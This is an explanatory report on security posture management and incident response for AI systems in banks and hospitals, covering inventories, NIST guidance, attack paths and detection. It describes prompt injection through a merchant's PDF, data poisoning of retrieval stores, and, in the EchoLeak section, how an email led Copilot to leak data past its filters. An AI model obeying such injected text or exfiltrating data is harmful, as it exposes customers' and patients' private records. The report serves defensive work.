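# Security posture management and automated incident response for AI systems in finance and health care

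## What protecting AI systems involves in a bank or a hospital

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loans, flag fraud and answer customers. Hospitals use it to read scans, predict which patients will get worse and write up consultations. Protecting these systems means knowing which ones the organisation runs, checking their settings and access rights, and fixing weaknesses. It also means noticing when a system is attacked or malfunctions, stopping the damage and restoring the service. Software now does part of this work, sometimes without waiting for human approval, and in both industries switching a system off can itself cause harm.

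Security posture is the state of an organisation's defences at a given moment: which systems it runs, how they are configured, who can reach them and which weaknesses remain. The AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a Japanese guide, adds that an organisation has a posture only if its preparations work, so showing a response team on an organisation chart is not enough. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is the continuous work of listing AI components, checking them against policy, ranking the weaknesses and tracking their repair. An AI component is any part of an AI system that someone can attack or change.

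### A dispute agent and a scribe

Two invented examples show common kinds of AI system. In the first, a customer tells her bank that she does not recognise a card payment of $240. The bank uses an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps and acts through tools. The agent reads her message, looks up the payment and asks the merchant for proof of the sale. It checks the reply against the bank's rules, then pays a refund, refuses one or passes the case to a member of staff. In the second, a hospital's AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, which then goes into the patient's record.

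| Component | The bank's dispute agent | The hospital's scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model rented from an outside provider; the bank's own fraud-scoring model | A speech-recognition model and a language model, both run by the vendor |
| Training data | Past disputes and their outcomes, for the fraud score | Recordings and notes that the vendor collected |
| Prompt | Standing instructions on refund limits and tone | Note templates for each specialty |
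| Retrieval store | Card-scheme rules, bank policy, merchants' evidence | Earlier notes, medication lists |
| Memory | The history of a case over several weeks | Each doctor's preferences |
| Tools | Payment look-up, fraud score, refund, letter to the customer | Saving a draft to the record |
| Credentials | An account that can read transactions and start refunds | An account that can read and write patient records |

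The bank's agent can move money by itself. The hospital's scribe cannot treat anyone, but if a tired doctor misses a wrong dose in its notes, the error becomes part of the record that the next doctor relies on. Protecting each system also depends on who owns it. The bank built the agent in its own cloud account around a rented model, while the hospital bought the scribe as a finished service and can see little of how it works.

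### Attacks, faults and criminals who use AI

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers, or protecting everyone else from attackers who use AI. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has separate headings for securing AI components, using AI in defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft, according to the project page, which is now called *Cyber SI Profile*. The new name reflects the term "super intelligence" (SI), which US federal agencies have used since autumn 2026 for what they previously called AI.

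That scheme stays within cybersecurity and has no separate heading for faults that no attacker caused. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, also leaves out inaccuracy and other failures without an adversary. This division is awkward for a bank or hospital, because nobody knows at first whether an attacker caused the problem. The AI Safety Institute observes that many AI incidents first appear to be ordinary cybersecurity incidents and are traced to the AI only after further analysis. *AI incident response plans*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, advises organisations to cover inaccurate and biased outputs in the same plan as attacks. The subject here is therefore both attacks on AI systems and faults in them, but not deepfake calls to a bank's help desk or AI-written phishing.

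Four terms cover much of what can go wrong.

Prompt injection is text that an AI system receives as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page. For example, a dishonest merchant could hide an instruction in a PDF receipt for the dispute agent to close the case in the merchant's favour.

Data poisoning is tampering with training or retrieval data to change what a model does. Someone who altered a medication list in an AI scribe's retrieval store could put the same wrong dose into many notes.

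Model extraction is an attack that recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters, and in extreme cases recovers enough to copy the model. Fraudsters with a working copy of a bank's fraud-scoring model could test false claims in private until one passed.

Model drift is a decline in a model's accuracy or calibration as the data it receives diverge from its training data. It can happen without an attacker. For example, a fraud-detection model trained on last year's scams will get worse when the scams change.

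Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for tampering with training data. The wider sense, which also covers tampering with a retrieval store, is more useful for a system such as the scribe, because an attacker who can edit that store doesn't need to interfere with training.

### Why ordinary security tools miss them

The bank's mail gateway scans the merchant's PDF for malicious code and finds none, since the file contains only words. The firewall lets the traffic through because it is of a permitted kind. The agent then requests a change to the case with its own valid credential, in the correct format, and the case system makes the change. The customer loses her refund even though every tool worked as intended.

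Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers learned to stop that attack by sending the command and the data separately. They can't do this with a language model, so filters have to detect attacks from the meaning of the text, and the same sentence may be harmless in one document and an attack in another.

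Poisoning is also hard to find because a model's behaviour lies in its weights, an enormous array of numbers adjusted by training, which nobody can read as code. When someone tampers with conventional software, an engineer can compare the code with a clean copy and read the lines that differ. A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) can confirm that the hospital's vendor received the same model that its supplier published, but not that the published model was clean. Vassilev and colleagues warn that scanning model files for known vulnerabilities is useful but will not detect a poisoned model, and that hidden triggers can survive both a customer's own fine-tuning and additional safety training. Researchers are trying to find these triggers by studying models' internal workings. Until that becomes routine, the advice is to treat the model as untrusted and to design the system around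 it so that a bad output can do little harm.

AI systems also make incidents harder to investigate. The AI Safety Institute argues in its guide that conventional detection worked because a system's parts stayed fairly fixed, so engineers could decide at the design stage what to log and what to count as abnormal. An AI system may consult different documents and services each time it runs, and staff may be unable to reproduce its behaviour afterwards. An AI scribe's weights may well stay the same between releases, so the guide goes too far in describing AI in general as updating itself during operation. But the patient, the retrieved notes and the conversation change every quarter of an hour, which is enough to make an earlier error hard to reproduce.

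Ordinary security tools are still necessary. *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, a page from the cloud security company Wiz, describes how AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data through one misconfigured access token. The same mistake could have happened in any cloud project.

### Where AI-SPM came from, and what it covers

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) began as a response to that kind of mistake. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) software scans an organisation's cloud accounts for unsafe settings. Data security posture management (DSPM) software finds where sensitive data is stored and who can access it. AI-SPM extends both to models, training data and the services around them. Wiz claims to have coined the term AI-SPM.

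The products arrived before an agreed definition did. Kovrr's *AI Security Posture Management* (2026) dates the first launches to 2025 and the flood to the RSA Conference of 2026, a security trade event. It finds four capabilities on which vendors converge:

- discovering models, whether a cloud provider manages them or the organisation hosts them itself;
- mapping which data reach training and retrieval;
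- detecting misconfigurations, such as exposed interfaces, unsecured keys and excessive access rights;
- analysing attack paths, which connects an exposed interface to the sensitive data that an intruder could reach through it.

Beyond that core, the vendors disagree about scope. Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)* limits the work to models, data, pipelines and services in the cloud. Cato Networks adds applications and agents, but acknowledges that the term is not a rigid standard. Rapid7 includes the behaviour of running systems and the detection of abusive prompts, which a security team might equally classify as attack detection. Vectra AI's *AI security posture management explained* calls for AI-SPM to govern agents as non-human actors. All of these companies have a commercial interest in the definition, and no neutral body has settled it.

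Cloud scanning is designed for assets in an account the organisation owns. The dispute agent runs in such an account, so a scan can list its retrieval store and show that its credential reaches more accounts than it needs. The scribe runs in the vendor's account, so the hospital's scanner may not detect it. Kovrr makes the same point about assistants that employees open in a browser and AI features that a supplier switches on inside approved software. Kovrr sells a product to fill that gap, but the argument follows from how the scanning works.

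Kovrr's other criticism concerns the target, meaning the approved state against which a system is compared. Without one, a scan produces a list of findings but no basis for deciding whether the system's posture is acceptable. The remedy is to define the target as attributes that software can test: whether the system handles sensitive data, whether a person reviews its output, and whether it is in production. A dispute agent that pays refunds without human review could then fail the check even though every setting is correct. No configuration check can establish whether a correctly configured agent will behave well in the future, because posture describes the system's state rather than the sequence of actions the agent will take.

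### From preparation to recovery

NIST's Special Publication 800-61, now in its third revision, is the usual reference for handling an incident from start to finish. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) groups the work under six functions. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, has matched each function to AI systems. The examples below adapt CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) to the bank and the hospital.

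| Function | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy and responsibilities | The bank names the people who may put a new model version into production |
| Identify | Understanding current risks | The bank lists the agent's datasets, model versions, prompts and software dependencies |
| Protect | Safeguards | The hospital limits the scribe's account to the records it needs |
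| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | The bank's monitoring picks up a run of refusals that all follow PDFs from one merchant |
| Respond | Action on a detected incident | The bank revokes a leaked key and returns the agent to a safe earlier version |
| Recover | Restoring systems and operations | The scribe's vendor rebuilds the model from a trusted baseline and tests it before drafts resume |

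The previous revision, from 2012, had a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were rare and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. In the new model, governing, identifying and protecting are continuous parts of general risk management, and organizations apply lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for the incident to end. The older cycle is still widely used. CoSAI bases its response workflow on it, and the AI Safety Institute attributes the four phases to revision 3, although they come from revision 2.

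Detection depends on telemetry, the records a running system produces, such as prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and tool calls. Response depends on playbooks, each a written sequence of steps for one kind of incident, which people or software can carry out. Nelson and colleagues expect people to follow them; CoSAI also describes CACAO, an OASIS format for playbooks that software can process. A playbook for prompt injection would state which alerts suggest an attack, how to judge severity, what to shut off, how to restore the service and whom to tell.

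The most urgent part of incident response is containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone has removed the cause. For example, a bank might withdraw the dispute agent's refund tool but leave the rest of the agent running. When an AI system is suspended, its work passes to a fallback, which may be a manual process, simpler rules or an earlier model. If the scribe goes down, doctors can type their own notes if the clinic has left them time to do it.

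The hospital also cannot take apart a service that someone else runs. Nelson and colleagues advise settling in the contract how incidents will be handled, including whether a provider may immediately deactivate a service to contain one. Turning off the scribe during a clinic would leave doctors without their notes, even if the vendor had sound security reasons for doing so.

### What regulation adds

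The NIST guidance is voluntary for private banks and hospitals. Their binding duties come from their sectors' rules, which change what counts as a good incident response.

Banks and hospitals must keep essential services running when they turn off a misbehaving AI system, whereas an online shop can turn off its chatbot and wait. A bank that suspends its dispute agent still has customers with missing money, and a hospital still has patients waiting. The security plan must therefore include a fallback for serving them. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that US and European banking regulators are scrutinising AI agents, cybersecurity safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption.

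Banks and hospitals must also be able to explain decisions made with AI. A customer who loses a dispute may have a right to reasons, and a low score from a model hardly counts as one. CoSAI counts decisions that nobody can justify in a regulated setting as a type of AI incident, even when no attacker was involved.

A security engineer would like to install a corrected model the same night, but changes may need validation first. Banks apply model risk management to the models they rely on, with an inventory, independent validation, monitoring and governance. An AI scribe that counts as a medical device falls under device rules. The delay has a technical reason as well as a legal one. NIST warns in its draft profile that even small changes to an AI system can bring risks that nobody can know without making the change and testing the result. It is therefore worth keeping an earlier, validated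 version ready.

Finally, the organisation may have to report what happened to a regulator, customers or patients. Nelson and colleagues recommend including every notification and breach-reporting duty in an organisation's cybersecurity requirements from the start. If the scribe copied one patient's history into another patient's note, the hospital would have to establish whose history it was, who had read the note and whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. It could establish this only from the scribe's telemetry, which consists largely of confidential consultations, so the hospital has to guard those records as closely as the notes.

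## Finding every AI system and assessing its weaknesses

Posture assessment is a repeating cycle of finding the organisation's AI systems, identifying and repairing their weaknesses, and checking again. Commercial tools automate much of this work in the cloud, but for systems that suppliers run, the security team still does much of it by asking people.

### Where to look

Cloud accounts are the easiest place to start, because the provider can list everything that runs in them. Wiz says its tool finds systems there such as Amazon Bedrock and self-hosted copies of Llama.

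Network traffic can reveal systems outside those accounts. For example, it reveals the hospital's scribe because the clinic's computers have to connect to the scribe's vendor. In the NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) suggest sorting traffic into four groups: internal traffic from people, internal traffic from scheduled programs, internal traffic from AI tools, and all external traffic. They concede that people and bots are hard to tell apart in external traffic. They also see value in tracking connections to the sites where developers download models and datasets, because those connections may reveal an attack through a supplier.

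A bank can find an AI system before it goes live by searching its code for traces such as the library a program uses to call a model. This search can't find AI inside purchased software, so someone also has to read the contracts and the suppliers' release notes. Megas and colleagues warn that AI embedded in purchased systems may be hard to identify, and a supplier can add it halfway through a contract. A hospital could ask every supplier at renewal whether the product uses AI, whose model it uses and where the data go.

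Identity logs record who signed in and which applications they authorised, such as an AI note-taker that a consultant connected to a hospital mailbox. They are most useful when each AI system has its own account, as Megas and colleagues recommend. If the dispute agent worked under a clerk's login, the bank could not separate the agent's refunds from the clerk's. NIST is still developing its advice on this. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a series on identity and authorisation for agents.

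Wiz reports that 25% of organisations do not know which AI services they are running, at least 81% use managed AI services, and at least 90% run self-hosted AI software. These figures come from Wiz's own reports, and the company sells discovery software. They also describe organisations in general, so they are weak evidence about a hospital that gets most of its AI inside other products.

### What to record

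Megas and colleagues recommend an inventory of the models, interfaces, keys, agents and data in AI used for cyber defence, along with their integrations and permissions. The list works equally well for other AI systems. The record below applies it to the invented scribe and adds what a response team would need in an incident.

| Field | Entry for the hospital's scribe |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Drafts clinic notes; the director of outpatient services is responsible |
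| Stage | In production |
| Supplier | The vendor's emergency contact and its contractual duties in an incident |
| Models and versions | A speech-recognition model and a language model, with release numbers |
| Data it reads | Consultation audio, earlier notes, medication lists |
| Origin of the data | The source of each dataset and the uses to which patients consented |
| Identity and permissions | One service account that can read and write 50,000 patients' records |
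| Tools | Saving a draft to the record |
| Text from outside | Referral letters and patients' messages filed among the notes |
| Outbound routes | Any web address that the scribe's page can load in a doctor's browser |
| Human review | The doctor corrects and signs every draft |
| Approved state | The agreed settings, the date of the last check and any open weaknesses |
| Telemetry and fallback | Where the vendor keeps the logs; doctors type their own notes |

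The entries for outside text and outbound routes are the easiest to leave out, because neither is an asset that anyone bought or installed. They matter most when the team looks for attack paths.

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) lists everything that goes into an AI system, with versions and origins, while the inventory record describes the system in use. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a popular machine-learning library, every system that depends on the library becomes vulnerable even though nobody has changed a setting. A bank with AI-BOMs can look up the affected systems instead of scanning for them during an incident. Kovrr proposes also listing the earlier models from which a fine-tuned model derives, since they may have faults of their own.

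Vendors use the term "AI bill of materials" (AI-BOM) differently. Wiz includes every model, service, development kit and data pipeline. Palo Alto Networks' AI-SPM documentation describes an AI-BOM that tracks software packages and development dependencies. A buyer who wants to know where the models came from should therefore ask to see a sample AI-BOM.

The hospital would have to get the scribe's AI-BOM from the vendor, preferably under a contract clause. According to the *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, most organisations will acquire large models with little or no means of determining the risks of running them. Even a complete AI-BOM does not solve this problem, because a model's name and version number do not show how risky it is to run.

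### How harmless permissions combine

A scan that checks permissions one at a time may approve each of them but miss the danger they pose together. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a combination found in many useful systems: access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out.

A bank's dispute agent can read customers' transactions, open merchants' PDFs and write to merchants to ask for evidence. An instruction hidden in a receipt could tell the agent to include the customer's other payments in its next letter. The bank cannot remove any of these three permissions without ending the service, but it can limit what the agent writes to merchants by restricting it to a fixed form with no room for a list of payments.

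An attack path is the chain of steps from something an attacker controls to something the organisation wants to protect. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, draws these chains as a graph. Each point is a stage of the system, such as a stored document or the model's output. Each arrow shows the technique that leads from one stage to the next and the condition that technique needs, and a defence works by removing an arrow.

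The survey's table is useful for posture work because it lists conditions that attacks depend on, and a team can look for these before any attack takes place. An attack through a cloud interface needs an over-broad credential, an attack through memory needs memory that the attacker can write to, and poisoning a retrieval index needs a way to alter the stored documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Under that assumption, a team can't rely on the model to stop an attack that passes through it, and has to block the attack path somewhere else.

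### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, demonstrated such a path in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mailboxes, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that needed only one email from outside the company.

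The email sat in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the email seemed relevant to it. Copilot then retrieved the email together with internal material. Following the instructions in the email, Copilot put the most sensitive information it had available into a web address disguised as the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

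Microsoft used a filter to detect injected instructions, but the researchers evaded it by wording theirs as if for a human reader. Copilot also removed external links from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from a list of permitted sites, but the researchers found a way round both defences. To the best of Ravia's knowledge, no customer setting could have prevented the attack, so a configuration scan would have found nothing to correct. A map of Copilot's reach would, however, have shown private data, outside email and a page that could load images from the web. A customer could still have reduced the possible loss by limiting which files each employee, and hence Copilot, could open.

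Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to act. EchoLeak is thus evidence that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, not of a breach.

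Ravia presents the attack as the first of its kind, and Aim sold a product against it. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both can be right, because the earlier attacks mostly relied on someone clicking a link or pointing a chatbot at a malicious page, and this one did not. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) proposes better filtering, keeping text from different sources apart, and restricting what the output can do. The last two look more promising because they do not depend on recognising the attack.

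### Checking against policy

Once the team knows what a system can reach, it compares the system with the organisation's rules. Wiz supplies ready-made rules to detect exposed addresses, excessive access and models without proper isolation. Palo Alto Networks lets customers write their own. Software can check a rule such as "no system may combine patient records, outside text and open web access" only if the inventory has fields for all three.

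NIST has two projects that could supply such rules, and neither is finished. One, the Cyber AI Profile, lists desired outcomes and proposes a priority for each, from 1 (highest) to 3. For securing AI systems, the draft gives priority 1 to data inventories, maps of data flows, separate identities and least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. In the draft, Megas and colleagues write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply to many of the other outcomes. The comment period closed on January 30, 2026. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May and is still reviewing the comments.

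The other project is a set of overlays, each a selection of security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned an overview and four volumes of controls, with the volume on AI agents last. It intended to publish the overview and the volume on predictive AI for comment by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated in October and still lists the January outline as the latest text. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

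| Concern | What vendors say their tools do | Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Overlay for predictive AI (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is running | Wiz and Palo Alto Networks list models, services and data automatically | Inventories of software, data and suppliers' services | Baseline configuration |
| What it can reach | Palo Alto Networks flags over-privileged agents; Wiz traces attack paths | Traceable identities, least privilege | Least privilege for users, services, models and pipelines |
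| Whether data can leave | Palo Alto Networks blocks exfiltration as it happens | Maps of data flows | Prevention of exfiltration |
| Where the parts came from | AI-BOM | Provenance of datasets, due diligence on suppliers | Provenance and authenticity of components |
| Untested weaknesses | Wiz scans models for known vulnerabilities | Records of new kinds of weakness, such as adversarial input | Threat modelling, penetration testing |
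| What happens on failure | Wiz sends findings to the team responsible | Plans to cut a model's access and restore an earlier version | Fail-safe procedures |

The vendors' column comes from product pages, which list features but don't show how often they work. The overlap is largest for inventories and permissions, which software can read from a cloud account. It is smaller for judging a supplier or planning for a failure, which people have to do mostly themselves.

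The outline's controls also match the lethal trifecta fairly well. Least privilege limits access to private data, a proposed control would restrict inputs to trusted sources, and another prevents exfiltration. But a team could implement all three separately, so threat modelling that considers them together is at least as important.

A bank could apply the outline to its fraud-scoring model now, with some adaptation, because NIST's two worked cases are predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants, and NIST assumes systems of moderate impact. The bank would have to wait for the volume on agents to do the same for the dispute agent. NIST is also revising the 2025 catalogue of attacks that it mapped to controls to build the overlays. In a November bulletin, NIST (2026) announced a new draft of the catalogue, focused on attacks on agents. Comments are open until December 18,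 2026.

### Ranking the weaknesses

A first scan usually produces more findings than anyone can fix. Palo Alto Networks ranks them by the sensitivity of the data involved. Wiz ranks a misconfigured interface on a test model far below the same fault on a production model with sensitive data. Kovrr argues for ranking by expected loss because severity grades give too many findings the same rank. A US bank would also compare its ranking with the risk tiers its examiner uses.

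This example calculates the scribe's expected loss from invented figures. The chance that a referral letter or message containing injected text arrives in a given month is 0.2, and the chance that the model follows the text is 0.05. The scribe's page can load any web address, so the chance that an outbound route is open is 1. Multiplying the three gives a 0.01 chance of a successful attack each month. If a successful attack exposed all 50,000 records, the expected loss would be 500 records a month (0.01 × 50,000).

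Restricting the page to a short list of approved addresses might cut the last factor to 0.02, which would bring the expected loss to 10 records a month. The table also shows the effect of instead limiting the scribe's account to the 400 patients with appointments that month, and what happens if the model always obeys.

| Case | Text arrives | Model obeys | Route open | Records exposed | Expected monthly loss |
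|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Outbound addresses restricted | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Account limited to current patients | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 400 | 4 |
| Both repairs | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 400 | 0.08 |
| As found, model always obeys | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Addresses restricted, model always obeys | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 200 |

The hospital loses no records in most months and all 50,000 about once in a hundred months, which averages out to 500 a month. The chance of at least one such loss over a year is about 11%, which may be a more useful number for a hospital board.

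The calculation assumes that the three factors are independent. They probably aren't in a targeted attack, because someone who has studied the scribe will send text that works and choose a route that is open. The EchoLeak attack got data out through a Microsoft service on the list of permitted sites, so even 0.02 could be optimistic for a restricted page.

The factors are also hard to estimate. The hospital knows how many referral letters it receives but not how many contain hidden instructions. It can plant test instructions and count how often the model follows them, but the result applies only to those instructions and that version of the model. The comparison between repairs is more reliable than the totals, because restricting the addresses divides the expected loss by 50 whatever the first two factors are, as long as the repair doesn't change them.

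### Repairing and checking again

A finding needs an owner who can act on it. Wiz recommends sending findings through the ticketing system developers already use. At the bank, the cloud team could narrow the dispute agent's credential in an afternoon. At the hospital, the owner of the scribe's account may have to negotiate with the vendor, and the finding may stay open for months. In that case, the hospital can record an exception with a reason, a temporary safeguard and an expiry date.

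The hospital should test the fix before closing the ticket. After restricting the outbound addresses, it could put a harmless instruction and a fictitious patient into a test copy of the scribe and see whether the patient's data still get out. It should also check that the notes are as good as before. Megas and colleagues recommend version control for every change to hardware, software, settings and training data, so that a team can tell which change caused a problem.

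Repaired systems drift from their approved state. Kovrr gives the example of a pilot that goes into production without anyone updating its settings. The pilot may have had broad access because it handled only test data, and now it handles real patient data. Nothing in the cloud account shows the change. Periodically reviewing each agent's privileges, which Megas and colleagues suggest for AI used in defence, would catch this. So would requiring a new assessment whenever a system's stage changes in the inventory.

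### What a posture scan misses

Some weaknesses appear only in use. An AI scribe that is configured correctly may still confuse two drugs when a patient has a strong accent. Megas and colleagues point out that AI systems may produce unexpected output when the input differs from their training data. Checking the settings can't identify those inputs in advance, so finding such faults takes testing before launch and runtime monitoring afterwards.

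Scanners are also better at finding published flaws than new techniques. Megas and colleagues expect new prompt injection methods to appear in AI journals sooner than in the usual sources of security information. EchoLeak was added to the public register of vulnerabilities only after Aim Labs had found it and told Microsoft. Someone on the security team therefore has to follow the research and try new attacks on the organisation's own systems.

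A hospital may also miss changes made by its suppliers. If the scribe's vendor replaces its language model overnight, the hospital's account, permissions and web addresses all look the same. The hospital can ask for advance notice in the contract and, where the vendor allows it, stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. It can also run the same twenty recorded consultations, with the patients' consent, through the scribe every week and compare the drafts. If they differ, the hospital can ask the vendor what it changed.

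The last gap is the AI that staff use without approval, such as a free chatbot into which a nurse pastes a discharge summary. Surveys have found this practice in health care too. Kovrr cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that through 2026 at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of internal policy rather than attacks. Kovrr goes too far when it concludes that cloud-based posture management is built for the other 20%. The 80% is a forecast, it measures transactions rather than harm, and a policy breach can also happen inside a cloud account that a scanner covers.

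The underlying problem is still real. Network and browser records can at least show which AI sites staff visit, though not much about a doctor who uses a private phone. Wiz observes that developers keep using unapproved tools when they have no clear route to an approved one, and the same is probably true of doctors and bank clerks. A hospital that blocks chatbots without offering an alternative may push their use onto private phones, where the hospital can no longer measure it.

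## Detecting attacks and abnormal behaviour

A merchant's PDF can change how the dispute agent behaves even after the agent has passed a configuration check. To detect this, the bank needs records of the agent's work and software that flags suspicious activity in them.

### The record of one dispute

Suppose the customer writes to the bank about the unfamiliar $240 payment, and the merchant answers with a PDF receipt. The table shows what the bank could record as the agent handles her case. It draws on a logging list from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, and on the stage-by-stage scheme that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*.

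| Point in the case | What the bank records | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's message, her account, the time, the version of the standing instructions | A change to the refund limit that nobody approved |
| Retrieved text | The source, date and fingerprint of each passage, including the merchant's PDF | A document that keeps turning up in unrelated disputes |
| Model version | The release of the language model and of the fraud score | A fault that began with an update |
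| Tool call | The tool, its parameters, the target account, any human approval, the result and its size | A look-up of a different customer |
| Memory change | The entry, its author, the old and new values | A false note about the merchant that will affect next week's decision |
| Output | The decision or letter, and where it went | Other payments listed in a letter to the merchant |

All six log entries need the same session identifier so that the bank can connect the PDF to the refused refund, even if they appear in separate logs. Zhang and colleagues also recommend tagging each response with the memory entries used to produce it. If the bank discovers a false memory entry in June, it can find every decision since March that relied on that entry.

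The log records what the agent read and did, but not why. An investigator can test whether the PDF influenced the agent by running the case again without it, if the bank kept the retrieved text and can still run the same model version.

### Keeping the records confidential

These records contain customers' purchases, and the scribe's records contain what patients told their doctors. Keeping less of the text makes attacks harder to detect. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on sessions in which agents used tools, and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detection scored 0.64 with only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, and 0.92 with the text of the calls and responses. Zavrak acknowledges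 that metadata may be the only option where privacy limits prevent inspecting content.

Redaction, one of several partial remedies, masks identifying details before storage. It works well for card numbers, which have a fixed format, but less well for consultations, where a rare diagnosis and the name of a village may identify the patient. It can also destroy evidence, because an investigator who suspects that the scribe is changing doses needs to see them.

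The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing a hash of a prompt, with the time, user and model, when the full text is too sensitive to keep. If a bank also keeps hashes of the files its agent receives and later obtains a malicious PDF, it can find every session that received an identical copy. But the bank cannot recover the text of an unknown attack from its hash, and the search will miss any copy that differs by even one character.

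Under restricted access, detectors could scan every consultation as it happens, but an analyst could open the text only after an alert. The system would record who opened it and why.

Short retention reduces what a thief can steal. Where its duties to preserve evidence allow, a hospital might delete full text after 30 days and keep the metadata for longer. But some attacks take much longer than 30 days to notice. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data poisoning in health care would commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months. This is a judgement based on hypothetical scenarios, but if it is roughly right, the hospital would have deleted the full text of the relevant consultations long before anyone looked.

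Abtahi and colleagues also argue that US and EU privacy law can hinder detection, because poisoning may be visible only across many patients or several hospitals. A single missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, and only someone with permission to compare patients' records could spot a suspicious pattern, such as forty missed tumours in the same demographic group. Keeping a small, closely guarded random sample of full records for a year might be a reasonable compromise.

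### Fixed rules and decoys

The simplest detector is a fixed rule, which raises an alert when a stated condition is met. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking text for invisible characters, for commands inside retrieved documents, and for sentences in a field that should hold only yes or no. Such rules need little computing power, but they miss attacks in unfamiliar wording and flag harmless text that happens to match. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, found that a monitor based on fixed patterns caught 86% of the bad behaviour but also flagged 78% of the harmless behaviour.

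Rules about actions are more dependable because the bank knows what its agent is supposed to do. The bank could raise an alert whenever the agent opens more than one customer's account in a dispute or sends a letter to an address not on file. These rules do not depend on how the attack is worded. They fail when the attacker wants something the agent is allowed to do, such as closing a case in the merchant's favour.

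The bank can also plant decoy data, such as a fictitious customer whom no employee or program has any reason to look up, and set an alert to go off if anyone does. It can do the same with a fake password left in a document. False alarms should be rare, although a backup program or an auditor may set one off. Decoys help detect an intruder who is browsing through records, but not a merchant who only wants to win one dispute. A hospital has to be more careful than a bank, because a fictitious patient on a ward list could waste a nurse's time or distort the bed count.

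### Classifiers that read the text

A classifier is a model that reads a text and scores how likely it is to contain an attack. The bank sets a threshold and blocks or flags any text that scores above it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models as classifiers on 9,175 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair were identical except that one contained a prompt injection, usually one found on a real website.

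OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the sixteen, but it flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. A much smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose flagged between 1.4% and 7.4%, depending on the page format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. At those prices, a bank with a million one-page sessions a day would pay about $180 a day for the smaller model and at least $19,000 for a frontier model. The bank could not assume the same accuracy, though, because merchants' receipts are not much like web pages.

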